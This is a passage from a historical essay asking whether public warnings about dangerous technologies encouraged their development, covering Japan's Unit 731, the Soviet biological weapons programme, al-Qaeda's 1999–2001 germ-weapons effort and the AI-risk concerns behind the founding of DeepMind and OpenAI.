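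Ishii's superiors also took an interest in forbidden weapons without needing a treaty to prompt them. Hiroaki Tanaka, a professor at Tokyo Denki University, writes that the Japanese military began studying gas warfare during the First World War and built up the means to wage it in the 1920s and 1930s. The military later used gas in China.

### Ishii's patrons and the occupation of Manchuria

In 1928 Ishii left for a two-year tour of medical facilities in Europe, the United States and Canada. He paid part of the cost himself and the army paid the rest. Nordmann says Ishii studied the use of gas in the First World War and looked into other countries' work on chemical and biological warfare. He can't have found many biological weapons, since the French programme was in a lull and the other Allied ones did not yet exist. Ishii had been arguing for such weapons before he left, so the tour did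 not give him the idea.

When Ishii returned, Koizumi Chikahiko, a senior army doctor, helped him become professor of immunology at the army's medical college in Tokyo. Harris quotes Koizumi as saying that "Ishii is a strange one, but I think he is good at his work." War minister Araki Sadao, General Nagata Tetsuzan and several radical colonels on the General Staff also supported Ishii. With the approval of the army's leaders, he opened a laboratory in Tokyo in 1932 to develop biological weapons.

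By then Ishii had begun to experiment on people against their will. Harris dates the first of these to 1930 and says that Ishii soon found Tokyo too public for them. The Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, solved this problem. The Kwantung Army, which occupied the territory, approved his plans. He received 300 men and 200,000 yen for a secret unit there, and the military police later supplied prisoners.

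The records are better from April 1936, when the Kwantung Army's chief of staff sent Tokyo a memorandum proposing a permanent unit. Emperor Hirohito approved it within months. The unit became Unit 731, the centre of a network that had 10,045 staff by the end of 1939. Specialists widely accept that about 3,000 people died at its main site.

The army's support and the occupation of Manchuria explain more about why the programme arose than the Protocol does, and there is no documentary evidence that the Protocol influenced it. Many people in 1925 could have read that diplomats had banned germ warfare, but very few had an army willing to fund work on it and a conquered territory in which to hide that work. Whether the programme would have existed without the Protocol is still not quite settled, because it depended heavily on Ishii, and there is no sign that anyone else in Japan was pressing for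 it in the 1920s. If the ban did convince him that germ weapons were worth developing, it may have mattered a great deal.

Ishii eventually found that he had overrated biological weapons. In February 1941, after the first large attacks on Chinese cities, he wrote in a report to the Kwantung Army's chief medical officer that spreading disease deliberately "is not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought." During a campaign the following year, Japan's biological attacks caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japanese troops and killed over 1,700 of them. According to Tsuneishi, the army's general staff then lost all confidence in biological weapons.

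Any harm the Protocol did through Ishii has to be weighed against its benefits. Zanders argues that governments which had promised not to use these weapons found it increasingly hard to justify spending money on them. The Protocol also prepared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

### Soviet work before the 1970s

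The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then enlarged its programme. The convention had no way to check whether members complied. Nordmann cites the Red Cross's explanation that inspections had seemed unnecessary because biological weapons were thought to offer no immediate military advantage.

By this time Soviet work on biological weapons was more than forty years old. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history of the subject, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas date the first programme from 1928 and describe a second generation, which drew on molecular biology, from the early 1970s until the Soviet Union collapsed. SIPRI's history of the early programmes has a chapter on Soviet military biology between 1920 and 1945, including its laboratories and testing grounds. Some of the rumours that alarmed Poland may therefore have been based on fact, though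 Zanders cautions that the press reports could have been wrong or planted.

The Soviet Union already had biological weapons before the 1970s, so Western actions in that decade could at most help explain why it expanded and modernised its programme just as the United States was giving up its own. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly worked on weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

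### Yuri Ovchinnikov and genetic engineering

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted and well-connected biochemist who ran a leading Moscow institute in his thirties. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, writes that Ovchinnikov read about advances in genetics in Western journals, saw that Soviet laboratories could not match them, and persuaded the military that the new techniques could produce better weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who helped to run the secret council that oversaw the research, also writes in his memoir *Biowarrior* (2003) that eminent academicians promoted the new programme.

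Neither Alibek nor Domaradskij was in a position to witness Ovchinnikov's early lobbying. Alibek joined the programme in 1975, straight from medical school. Domaradskij ran an institute in Rostov until 1973, when he moved to Moscow to join the new organisation. Russia still keeps the founding decrees secret, so Leitenberg and Zilinskas had to rely heavily on interviews and memoirs. But the two memoirs broadly agree, and both men knew many of the people involved, which makes the story of the lobbying plausible, though undocumented.

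It also fits what Soviet biologists needed at the time. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, crippled the field until the mid-1960s. Biologists badly wanted modern equipment and foreign supplies, and the military could pay for them. A scientist in Ovchinnikov's position could have stressed the military uses of genetics mainly to rescue his discipline, much as Frederick Banting's hopes for medical research became mixed up with his fear of Germany.

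None of this shows that Western warnings about scientific progress, as distinct from the progress itself, helped him. The best-known warning came too late. The American biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published the first experiment in joining DNA from different sources in 1972. Scientists publicly raised safety concerns about such work in 1973, and in July 1974 Berg and others asked researchers to suspend some experiments. Biologists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Soviet scientists attended, but Biopreparat was by then more than a year old, and the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

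Some earlier warnings were better timed. In 1969 Donald MacArthur, a research official at the Pentagon, told a congressional committee that within five to ten years scientists might be able to create disease agents unknown in nature. In August 1970 the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg addressed the disarmament committee in Geneva, which included the Soviet Union. He supported a ban on biological weapons and warned that without one, molecular biology could lead to an arms race in far more dangerous weapons.

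Soviet officials could easily have known of both statements, and an ambitious scientist could have quoted them effectively. Somebody plausibly did, but neither memoir contains firm evidence of it. Ovchinnikov would have read about gene splicing in the journals even if no Western scientist had publicly worried about it. Without the warnings he would have had one fewer argument, but he would still have had his main one, that the West was ahead.

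SIPRI prepared a survey of chemical and biological weapons in the early 1970s. In a preface, it dismissed the fear that the survey would pass on dangerous knowledge, because "Governments find things out for themselves." That was a reasonable view of a government that had studied these weapons since the 1920s. But if Alibek is right, the Soviet military did not grasp the importance of the new genetics until a scientist explained it.

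### The American double agents

David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) is mostly about nerve gas, though writers often cite it as evidence that the United States tricked the Soviet Union into expanding its biological programme. It tells the story of Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant whom Soviet military intelligence thought it had recruited. Directed by the FBI, Cassidy gave the Soviets thousands of pages of documents over some two decades, including misleading material about a nerve agent that American chemists had failed to make usable. The Americans hoped that the Soviets would waste time and money on it. Wise documents this operation well, and considers whether it instead helped Soviet chemists towards new weapons.

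*Polyakov's Run* (2000), an article by Raymond Garthoff in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that American intelligence had also used double agents to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst who had taken part in arms control talks with the Soviet Union, thought this might have encouraged the Soviet programme's expansion.

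Garthoff was well informed, and the nerve gas operation shows that American intelligence was willing to run this kind of deception, so a biological one is plausible. The effect on Soviet policy is much less certain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas devote a chapter to American disinformation, but no published Soviet document is known to show that the people who approved the expansion had seen the false reports, let alone believed them.

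Soviet officials distrusted the Americans. Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the work had merely become more secret. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme.

Soviet officials could have come to this belief without a double agent. They were running a secret programme behind a civilian front and could easily imagine that their rivals were doing the same. They also gained some real evidence in 1975, when a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order to destroy them. This came too late to explain the founding of Biopreparat, but it would have helped to confirm the suspicion.

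Even if the deception did contribute to the expansion, it would be little evidence that warnings are dangerous, because the double agents were lying about what the United States was doing to mislead an enemy. It would be another false alarm, like the fear of a German atomic bomb, and would not show that Lederberg should have kept quiet in Geneva. Nixon's renunciation was a public and essentially true statement that the weapons were not worth having. If the false reports reached Soviet leaders, they gave those leaders another reason not to believe it.

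## Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Mohammed Atef, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee, that the enemy had drawn their attention to biological weapons "by repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply with easily available materials". Nobody has found a statement by Ishii or Ovchinnikov that a Western warning led him to such weapons. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a weapons programme the following month. It was small and short of money, and the American invasion of Afghanistan ended it in late 2001.

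### The computer from Kabul

The message was discovered by luck, because Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, needed to replace a smashed laptop. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he paid $1,100 for two computers that a thief had taken from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of one, an IBM desktop.

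American officials confirmed that the files were authentic, as Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reported. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) described hundreds of documents dating back to early 1997. Some memos called al-Qaeda "the company". One letter requested an interview with Ahmed Shah Massoud, the anti-Taliban commander, whom two men posing as journalists killed in September 2001.

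René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote Zawahiri's message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri wrote that he had read most of a book on chemical and biological weapons and found it useful. He compared the weapons' destructive power to that of nuclear weapons, attached a list of further reading, and advised finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed.

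In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), Milton Leitenberg thinks the book may have been a volume of the SIPRI survey from the early 1970s. If so, SIPRI's assurance that governments find things out for themselves did not apply to Zawahiri, who lacked a government's resources. His reading list included *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), a warning about biological warfare by the bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury.

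The message is much better evidence of exposure and motive than anything in the Japanese or Soviet cases, because Zawahiri wrote it before the programme began, in private, to a colleague he had no obvious reason to mislead. He probably meant that al-Qaeda's leaders had not taken germ warfare seriously. He can't have meant that they had never heard of it, since he was a trained surgeon and the subject had been in newspapers and novels all his life. The Long War Journal (2005) describes the message as a complaint that the organisation had been slow to recognise what such weapons could do. On that reading, the American warnings were an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom thought would shorten an attacker's search.

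### The American warnings

American officials had good reasons to worry about biological weapons in the 1990s, which Douglas Lovelace of the US Army War College lists in a foreword to Leitenberg's study. Between 1989 and 1992 the officials learned of the huge Soviet programme. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had produced biological weapons. That year investigators also found that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had spent four years trying to make biological weapons.

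The most famous warning came on 16 November 1997, when Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television. He said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg calls this prediction greatly exaggerated. Cohen's immediate concern was Iraq, which was obstructing weapons inspectors, but his warning was broadcast to the public.

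That autumn Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a novel about an attack on New York with an engineered virus. President Clinton read it and asked his officials whether such an attack was possible. In April 1998 he discussed the threat with a group of scientists that included Joshua Lederberg, who had warned the disarmament committee in Geneva about molecular biology in 1970. In May Clinton announced a stockpile of medicines and vaccines, and in January 1999 he proposed spending nearly $1.4 billion on protection against chemical and biological terrorism. Other people were also urging him to act, so the novel was not the only influence on this defensive programme. Still, the evidence that Preston influenced Clinton is stronger than the evidence that Wells influenced Szilard's physics.

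In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described chemical and biological agents as relatively easy to obtain and said their users would not need large or expensive facilities. Richard Danzig, who became Secretary of the Navy the following year, called biological weapons "so potent and so cheap". Two public health experts, D. A. Henderson and Michael Osterholm, popularised the saying that an attack was a matter of when, not whether.

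Zawahiri did not name the warnings he had in mind. Leitenberg identifies them with Cohen's broadcast, but his source is a personal communication. Pita and Gunaratna say only that Cohen was "possibly" responsible, and add that a photograph of him with the sugar was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Even if the photograph existed, it would not show that Zawahiri saw it before April 1999. Zawahiri's wording is closer to the claims about easy production than to Cohen's claim about casualties. He also wrote that the enemy had expressed these concerns repeatedly, so he would probably have read much the same thing elsewhere without Cohen's broadcast.

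### The programme

Atef and Zawahiri gave their project a code name that translates as "yogurt" and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They put a chemist who used the name Abu Khabab in charge. A file dated 26 May 1999 credited him with "significant progress", according to CBS News. But after several months Zawahiri called the early work, which seems to have been on chemical weapons, "wasted effort and money".

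The budget was very low. Sara Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that al-Qaeda had paid $1.5 million, several hundred times as much, for uranium in Sudan. Perhaps the leaders gave biological weapons a low priority, or had little cash in 1999. They may instead have believed what the Americans had said about cost, in which case the exaggeration encouraged them to start and misled them about what the work would take.

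Al-Qaeda followed Zawahiri's advice to look for specialists. In June 1999 another message stressed the need to recruit qualified people from educational institutions. The first important recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council, who travelled in Europe looking for contacts and supplies. In his letters to Zawahiri, Ahmed described failures and complained about money. Leitenberg concludes from the letters that Ahmed was willing to use his professional standing to help al-Qaeda but not to do the laboratory work himself. In 2000 Zawahiri, unhappy with Ahmed's results and attitude, dropped him.

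Atef then asked Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, to help find a replacement. They found Yazid Sufaat through an allied group in Southeast Asia. Sufaat was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps and had a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. He spent several months of 2001 working at a laboratory near Kandahar. He abandoned the laboratory when the invasion began and eventually went to Indonesia, where a man at a microbiology institute refused to help him restart the work. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001, and the government released him in 2008.

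The warnings therefore pass the test of action as well, since al-Qaeda's leaders approved money, recruited staff and set up a laboratory.

### How far it got

Leitenberg, who obtained declassified copies of the letters, believes that al-Qaeda never acquired a dangerous strain of any disease and had not begun laboratory work by the time American troops arrived. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence, took a more alarming view. Its *Case Study* of Afghanistan described the biological programme as "extensive, well-organized" and further along than analysts had realised. The commission cited reports that al-Qaeda had acquired several agents, possibly as early as 1999, and had grown the one it most wanted, but acknowledged that the reports might be unreliable.

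Leitenberg points out that American intelligence had known almost nothing about the programme, so anything the army found was bound to look advanced by comparison. One member of the commission told him to be at least as sceptical of this intelligence as of the earlier claims about Iraq.

Harmouch sides with the commission and writes that al-Qaeda's scientists did obtain anthrax strains. She quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the question after September 11 and considered the programme methodical and professional. But according to the Deccan Herald, he also said the scientists had apparently not managed to turn anthrax into a weapon before they fled. The commission agreed that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons. None of these writers thinks al-Qaeda had a usable biological weapon, but they disagree about how promising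 its research was.

Harmouch credits American pressure with preventing any successful al-Qaeda attack of this kind on the United States. That is plausible for the years after 2001. Before then, al-Qaeda had more than two years under Taliban protection in Afghanistan, the sort of safe haven in which Shapiro and Siegel thought a larger group could do serious research, but it achieved very little. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and also failed to make a biological weapon, which suggests that the work was much harder than American officials had said.

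### Leitenberg's criticism

Leitenberg argues that official exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorist interest in biological weapons, to the extent that such interest existed. He traces the problem to officials calling the whole subject "bioterrorism", which made it easy to credit small groups with abilities that only large state programmes had shown. In his view, officials also overlooked how hard it is to make a biological weapon, which takes several distinct skills, some of which took the American and Soviet programmes years to develop. He argues that terrorists heard these statements too, and that a decade of public discussion suggested to them, at least in general terms, which paths to follow.

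His account of the exaggeration is persuasive. The databases he cites contain very few real biological attacks and a great many hoaxes, which some analysts had counted as biological incidents. His evidence does not fully support his causal claim, because almost all of it comes from one organisation. Both of the earlier groups he treats as serious cases acted before the alarm that he dates from 1995. The Rajneesh cult contaminated food in Oregon in 1984, and Aum Shinrikyo began its biological work in 1990.

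Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Afghan Arabs Part Two* (2005), part of a serialised book about Arab fighters in Afghanistan, describes a belief among the fighters that the United States was exaggerating the danger of biological weapons to make Muslims too frightened even to read about them. A leader who believed this would have had an extra reason to read about them, much as Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* attracted readers. But the account appeared four years after al-Qaeda's programme ended, and by then the group may have found it useful to accuse Washington of scaremongering.

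### What al-Qaeda would have done anyway

Al-Qaeda was interested in unconventional weapons well before Cohen's broadcast. Its attempt to buy uranium dates from bin Laden's years in Sudan, which he left in 1996. According to Pita and Gunaratna, when al-Qaeda formalised its structure in the early 1990s, it included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Abu Khabab had also been at work before April 1999, either independently or for Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which Zawahiri led.

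The evidence for earlier biological work is weaker. American intelligence agencies had information from the late 1990s that al-Qaeda members were training in crude methods of making toxins, but the WMD Commission gives no exact date. On 6 March 1999, six weeks before Zawahiri's message, a London newspaper reported that defendants before an Egyptian military court had confessed that bin Laden's followers had bought germs by post. The article, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999), relied on the prosecution's file. Confessions in such a trial are poor evidence, and these included the unlikely claim that factories in former Soviet bloc countries would supply deadly diseases to anyone who asked. Zawahiri's message and his recruits' later failures are also hard to explain if the germs existed.

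George Tenet, then director of the CIA, thought that Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. It would have been an obvious example to follow, as it showed that a private group could make and use a chemical weapon. Zawahiri instead attributed the interest to the enemy's statements, at least in the published part of his message. The two explanations overlap, because the attack was one of the reasons American officials were issuing warnings.

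Al-Qaeda's leaders may also have wanted a deterrent. Bin Laden said in 2001 that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, neither programme was advanced enough to deter anyone. The article also suggests that the group may have turned to biological weapons around 1999 because its nuclear efforts had stalled.

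Al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium and already knew a chemist working on weapons, so it would very probably have considered biological weapons before long even without the American warnings. Zawahiri thought his colleagues had been slow to do so, and without the warnings they might have taken longer, perhaps by a year or two. The programme produced nothing usable before the invasion, so any acceleration did little direct harm.

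### What the warnings paid for

The warnings also helped to raise money for defence. Leitenberg reports that some people admit the exaggeration but defend it, because they think politicians would not otherwise have paid for any preparations. Some of those preparations proved useful in the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States and killed five people. A Florida laboratory in a network founded two years earlier identified the first case, and the new national stockpile supplied antibiotics. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. If that is right, the warnings from Cohen and Danzig did not inspire the attack, because Ivins already knew about anthrax.

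But the benefits were uneven. From October 1999, while Cohen was still in office, the Pentagon was selling surplus laboratory equipment at about a tenth of its original cost, and some of it went to buyers abroad. Biodefence spending grew greatly after the 2001 attacks. Leitenberg complained that the National Institutes of Health would receive $1.76 billion for biodefence research in 2006 but spend only $120 million on influenza, which he considered a much greater danger.

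Warnings might have brought the same benefits without telling terrorists that the weapons were easy to make. In WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), Peter Klein, a producer for the television programme *60 Minutes*, said he had "chills" when he read Zawahiri's message and realised that the enemy it referred to might include journalists like him. His best-known report on the subject first aired in October 2000, too late to have influenced Zawahiri. It was meant to persuade officials to train doctors to recognise smallpox, but it also featured experts explaining how simple an attack would be. Klein and his colleagues had often discussed how much to reveal, and he was confident that no viewer could build a weapon from what they broadcast. Limiting the details would not have prevented the interest Zawahiri described, which came from hearing that the weapons were simple to produce.

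Doctors can learn to recognise a rare disease without hearing that terrorists could easily spread it, but politicians want to know how likely an attack is before they pay to prepare for one. An honest official in 1998 would have had to tell them that a biological attack could be terrible but would be very difficult for terrorists to carry out, and Congress might well have spent the money on something else.

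## Concern about AI risk and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Several founders and early backers of DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that have led AI development, believed that AI might destroy humanity, and some gave that as their reason for building it. Unlike al-Qaeda's leaders, who took up biological weapons to do harm, the founders and backers did not want to do harm.

The warnings that the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had heard came from a small group of writers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, hoping to build such a machine, but he soon concluded that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, which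 later became MIRI, began holding Singularity Summits in 2006, where people who expected superhuman AI could meet scientists and investors. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience. Anyone who accepted the argument also had to accept that machines could match human intelligence and would then be enormously powerful, which few computer scientists were saying in public.

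### How DeepMind found its first investor

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, came to believe in AGI through a more optimistic book, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his views around 2001, after the book convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that anyone who found algorithms to exploit this growth would benefit, and that by the 2020s computers would be learning from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and he gave Patel the same odds in 2023.

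Legg was also worried. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely humanity was to die out within about a year of human-level AI, he guessed "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg was running an AGI company when he said this. He gave part of his reasoning when the interviewer asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before trying to build it. He saw "a chicken and egg issue", because nobody could make a machine safe without some understanding of how it would work. He also thought that awareness of the danger was too low, but that raising it could backfire. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

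Legg and Hassabis had met at a lecture on AI safety, according to *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Mallaby about his history of DeepMind. They went to America to look for funding. In *Book Review*, the blogger millicosm retells Mallaby's account of the trip, in which Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel, who had grown rich from PayPal and Facebook and was already funding Yudkowsky's institute, became DeepMind's first backer.

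The Summit thus gave the founders access to a wealthy man who would listen, at a time when hardly any investor took AGI seriously. This does not show that Thiel acted on Yudkowsky's warning. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on the forum LessWrong, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he would not invest more, on the grounds that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone investing to make AI safe would have had little reason to care whether the idea was fashionable.

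### Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested in DeepMind because he thought AI was dangerous. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said he was most persuaded by the argument about recursive self-improvement, Good's idea of a machine that makes itself more intelligent. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1% of the company. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) quotes his philosophy, "I want to displace money that doesn't care", and reports that he thought he had failed.

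Tallinn's plan depended on displacing other investors' money. If a company has more willing investors than it needs, a cautious investor can take a careless one's place and gain some influence without speeding up the research, but if the company is short of money, the cautious investor pays for more research. DeepMind seems to have been closer to the second situation, because by Mallaby's account its funding became uncomfortably tight before 2014.

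Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, also invested in DeepMind. He said in a 2014 television interview that he was not looking for a return and wanted to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out badly. He bragged about the investment to Google co-founder Larry Page, and according to the LessWrong *Book review* this may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. If so, Musk created an attention hazard in a private conversation and helped Google, the company whose power over AI he came to fear most, acquire its leading AI laboratory.

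### The conditions of the Google sale

Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, reportedly to safeguard it for humanity. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

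The founders also asked for two safeguards, which TBPN Digest lists as formal conditions of the sale: Google would not use the technology for weapons, and an independent committee would oversee any use of AGI. Few start-ups would have used their bargaining power to get either, so the conditions are good evidence that the founders' concern was sincere.

Neither safeguard had much effect. In 2015 DeepMind gathered a group of philosophers and technologists to begin the promised oversight. Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful project, and he let Musk host the meeting at SpaceX to draw in possible competitors. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing OpenAI. Mallaby describes this as a double-cross, but Musk had agreed to the outline of a rival laboratory by 24 June,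 so the meeting could have given him the idea only if it took place before then.

Hassabis later told Mallaby that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing at a critical moment. The ban on military work lasted longer, but according to the 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Google has since agreed to let the American Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

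### The emails that started OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the rival laboratory. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he called for government regulation. His correspondence with Musk became public through a lawsuit, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* reproduces it. A commenter there says that both men had read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

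On 25 May Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, and if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

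Altman's email is one of the clearest statements of why someone who accepts a warning about a technology would decide to build it. His reasoning depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody could stop AI, for which he offered no argument. He also did not address whether a second laboratory would make the first one hurry. He took the Manhattan Project as a model, but its physicists had raced a German bomb programme that barely existed.

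A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. Altman had also prepared a letter calling for regulation. He proposed releasing it only after the laboratory was under way, with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

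Altman may have been right that a letter from someone with a laboratory would carry more weight, and he expected more people to sign once it was out. But he had written two posts warning the public about AI that spring, and by June he was scheduling the next warning around the launch of an AI company.

In November he promised that the laboratory's rules would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wanted the founders' announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire, and he proposed saying that the group had $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, so he told Brockman to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. Musk eventually gave about $38 million.

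On 8 December, Musk and Altman each drafted opening paragraphs for OpenAI's announcement. Both versions said that OpenAI would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any duty to make money, and that AI should extend individual human wills. Neither mentioned a danger to human survival. The statement OpenAI published three days later did say, further down, that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly. Musk had told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

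### Fear of DeepMind

In private messages after the launch, the founders expressed more fear than they had in the public statement, but they were mostly afraid of a competitor. In February 2016 Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later he told Brockman, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

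DeepMind, unlike the German bomb project, really was trying to build what its rivals feared. Musk still had a distorted view of it. Hassabis did want a single project, but his aim was to avoid a race. Musk cited *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had once worked on, as evidence that Hassabis was an evil genius. Musk also misjudged OpenAI's prospects. In December 2018, after leaving its board, he put its chance of being relevant at 0% and lamented that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", according to an index of court exhibits by Tech Emails.

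Someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk on 2 January 2016. This person wrote that Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI in interviews, and that there were good arguments that their approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

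### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk fell out with the others in 2017, when they concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. He wanted to be chief executive with majority control. Brockman and Sutskever objected that he, like them, feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, yet was asking for a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. Musk left in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had founded with them.

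Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's account that he told Larry Page AI might be dangerous and Page called him a "specieist", someone who puts humans ahead of digital minds. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that he focused more on AI when neither Obama nor Google dealt with the risks.

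The argument with Page probably took place. The *New York Times* has described it as happening in front of guests at a party. Accounts disagree about the date. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013, which would mean that Musk tried to buy DeepMind after the argument and helped to found OpenAI about two years after it. The insult alone therefore seems unlikely to fully explain why he helped to found OpenAI. Musk was also giving evidence in a case that depended on his having had a charitable purpose.

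OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Their cross-examination somewhat weakened his claim that he had acted for the sake of safety. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that they confronted him about having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". He also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although his own AI company, xAI, issues them.

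On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His claim against Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, also failed (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury never had to decide whether the founders had abandoned their mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Since no court has ruled on anybody's motives, the case is useful to a historian for its documents and testimony.

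### Motive and message

The evidence doesn't neatly separate founders who were really afraid from founders who used fear to raise money. Altman's first email to Musk contained a serious argument, but it was also a pitch to a rich man who had publicly called AI a threat. Altman had published his own fears three months earlier, so he is unlikely to have invented them for Musk.

Musk's complaint about "extreme mental stress" is harder to explain as a sales technique, because he sent it to an employee who already agreed with him, in a discussion of salaries. His donations also suggest that his fear was sincere. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research at about the same time, and nearly four times as much to OpenAI, which set out to build AGI. One would expect that split from someone who feared a rival's AI more than AI in general.

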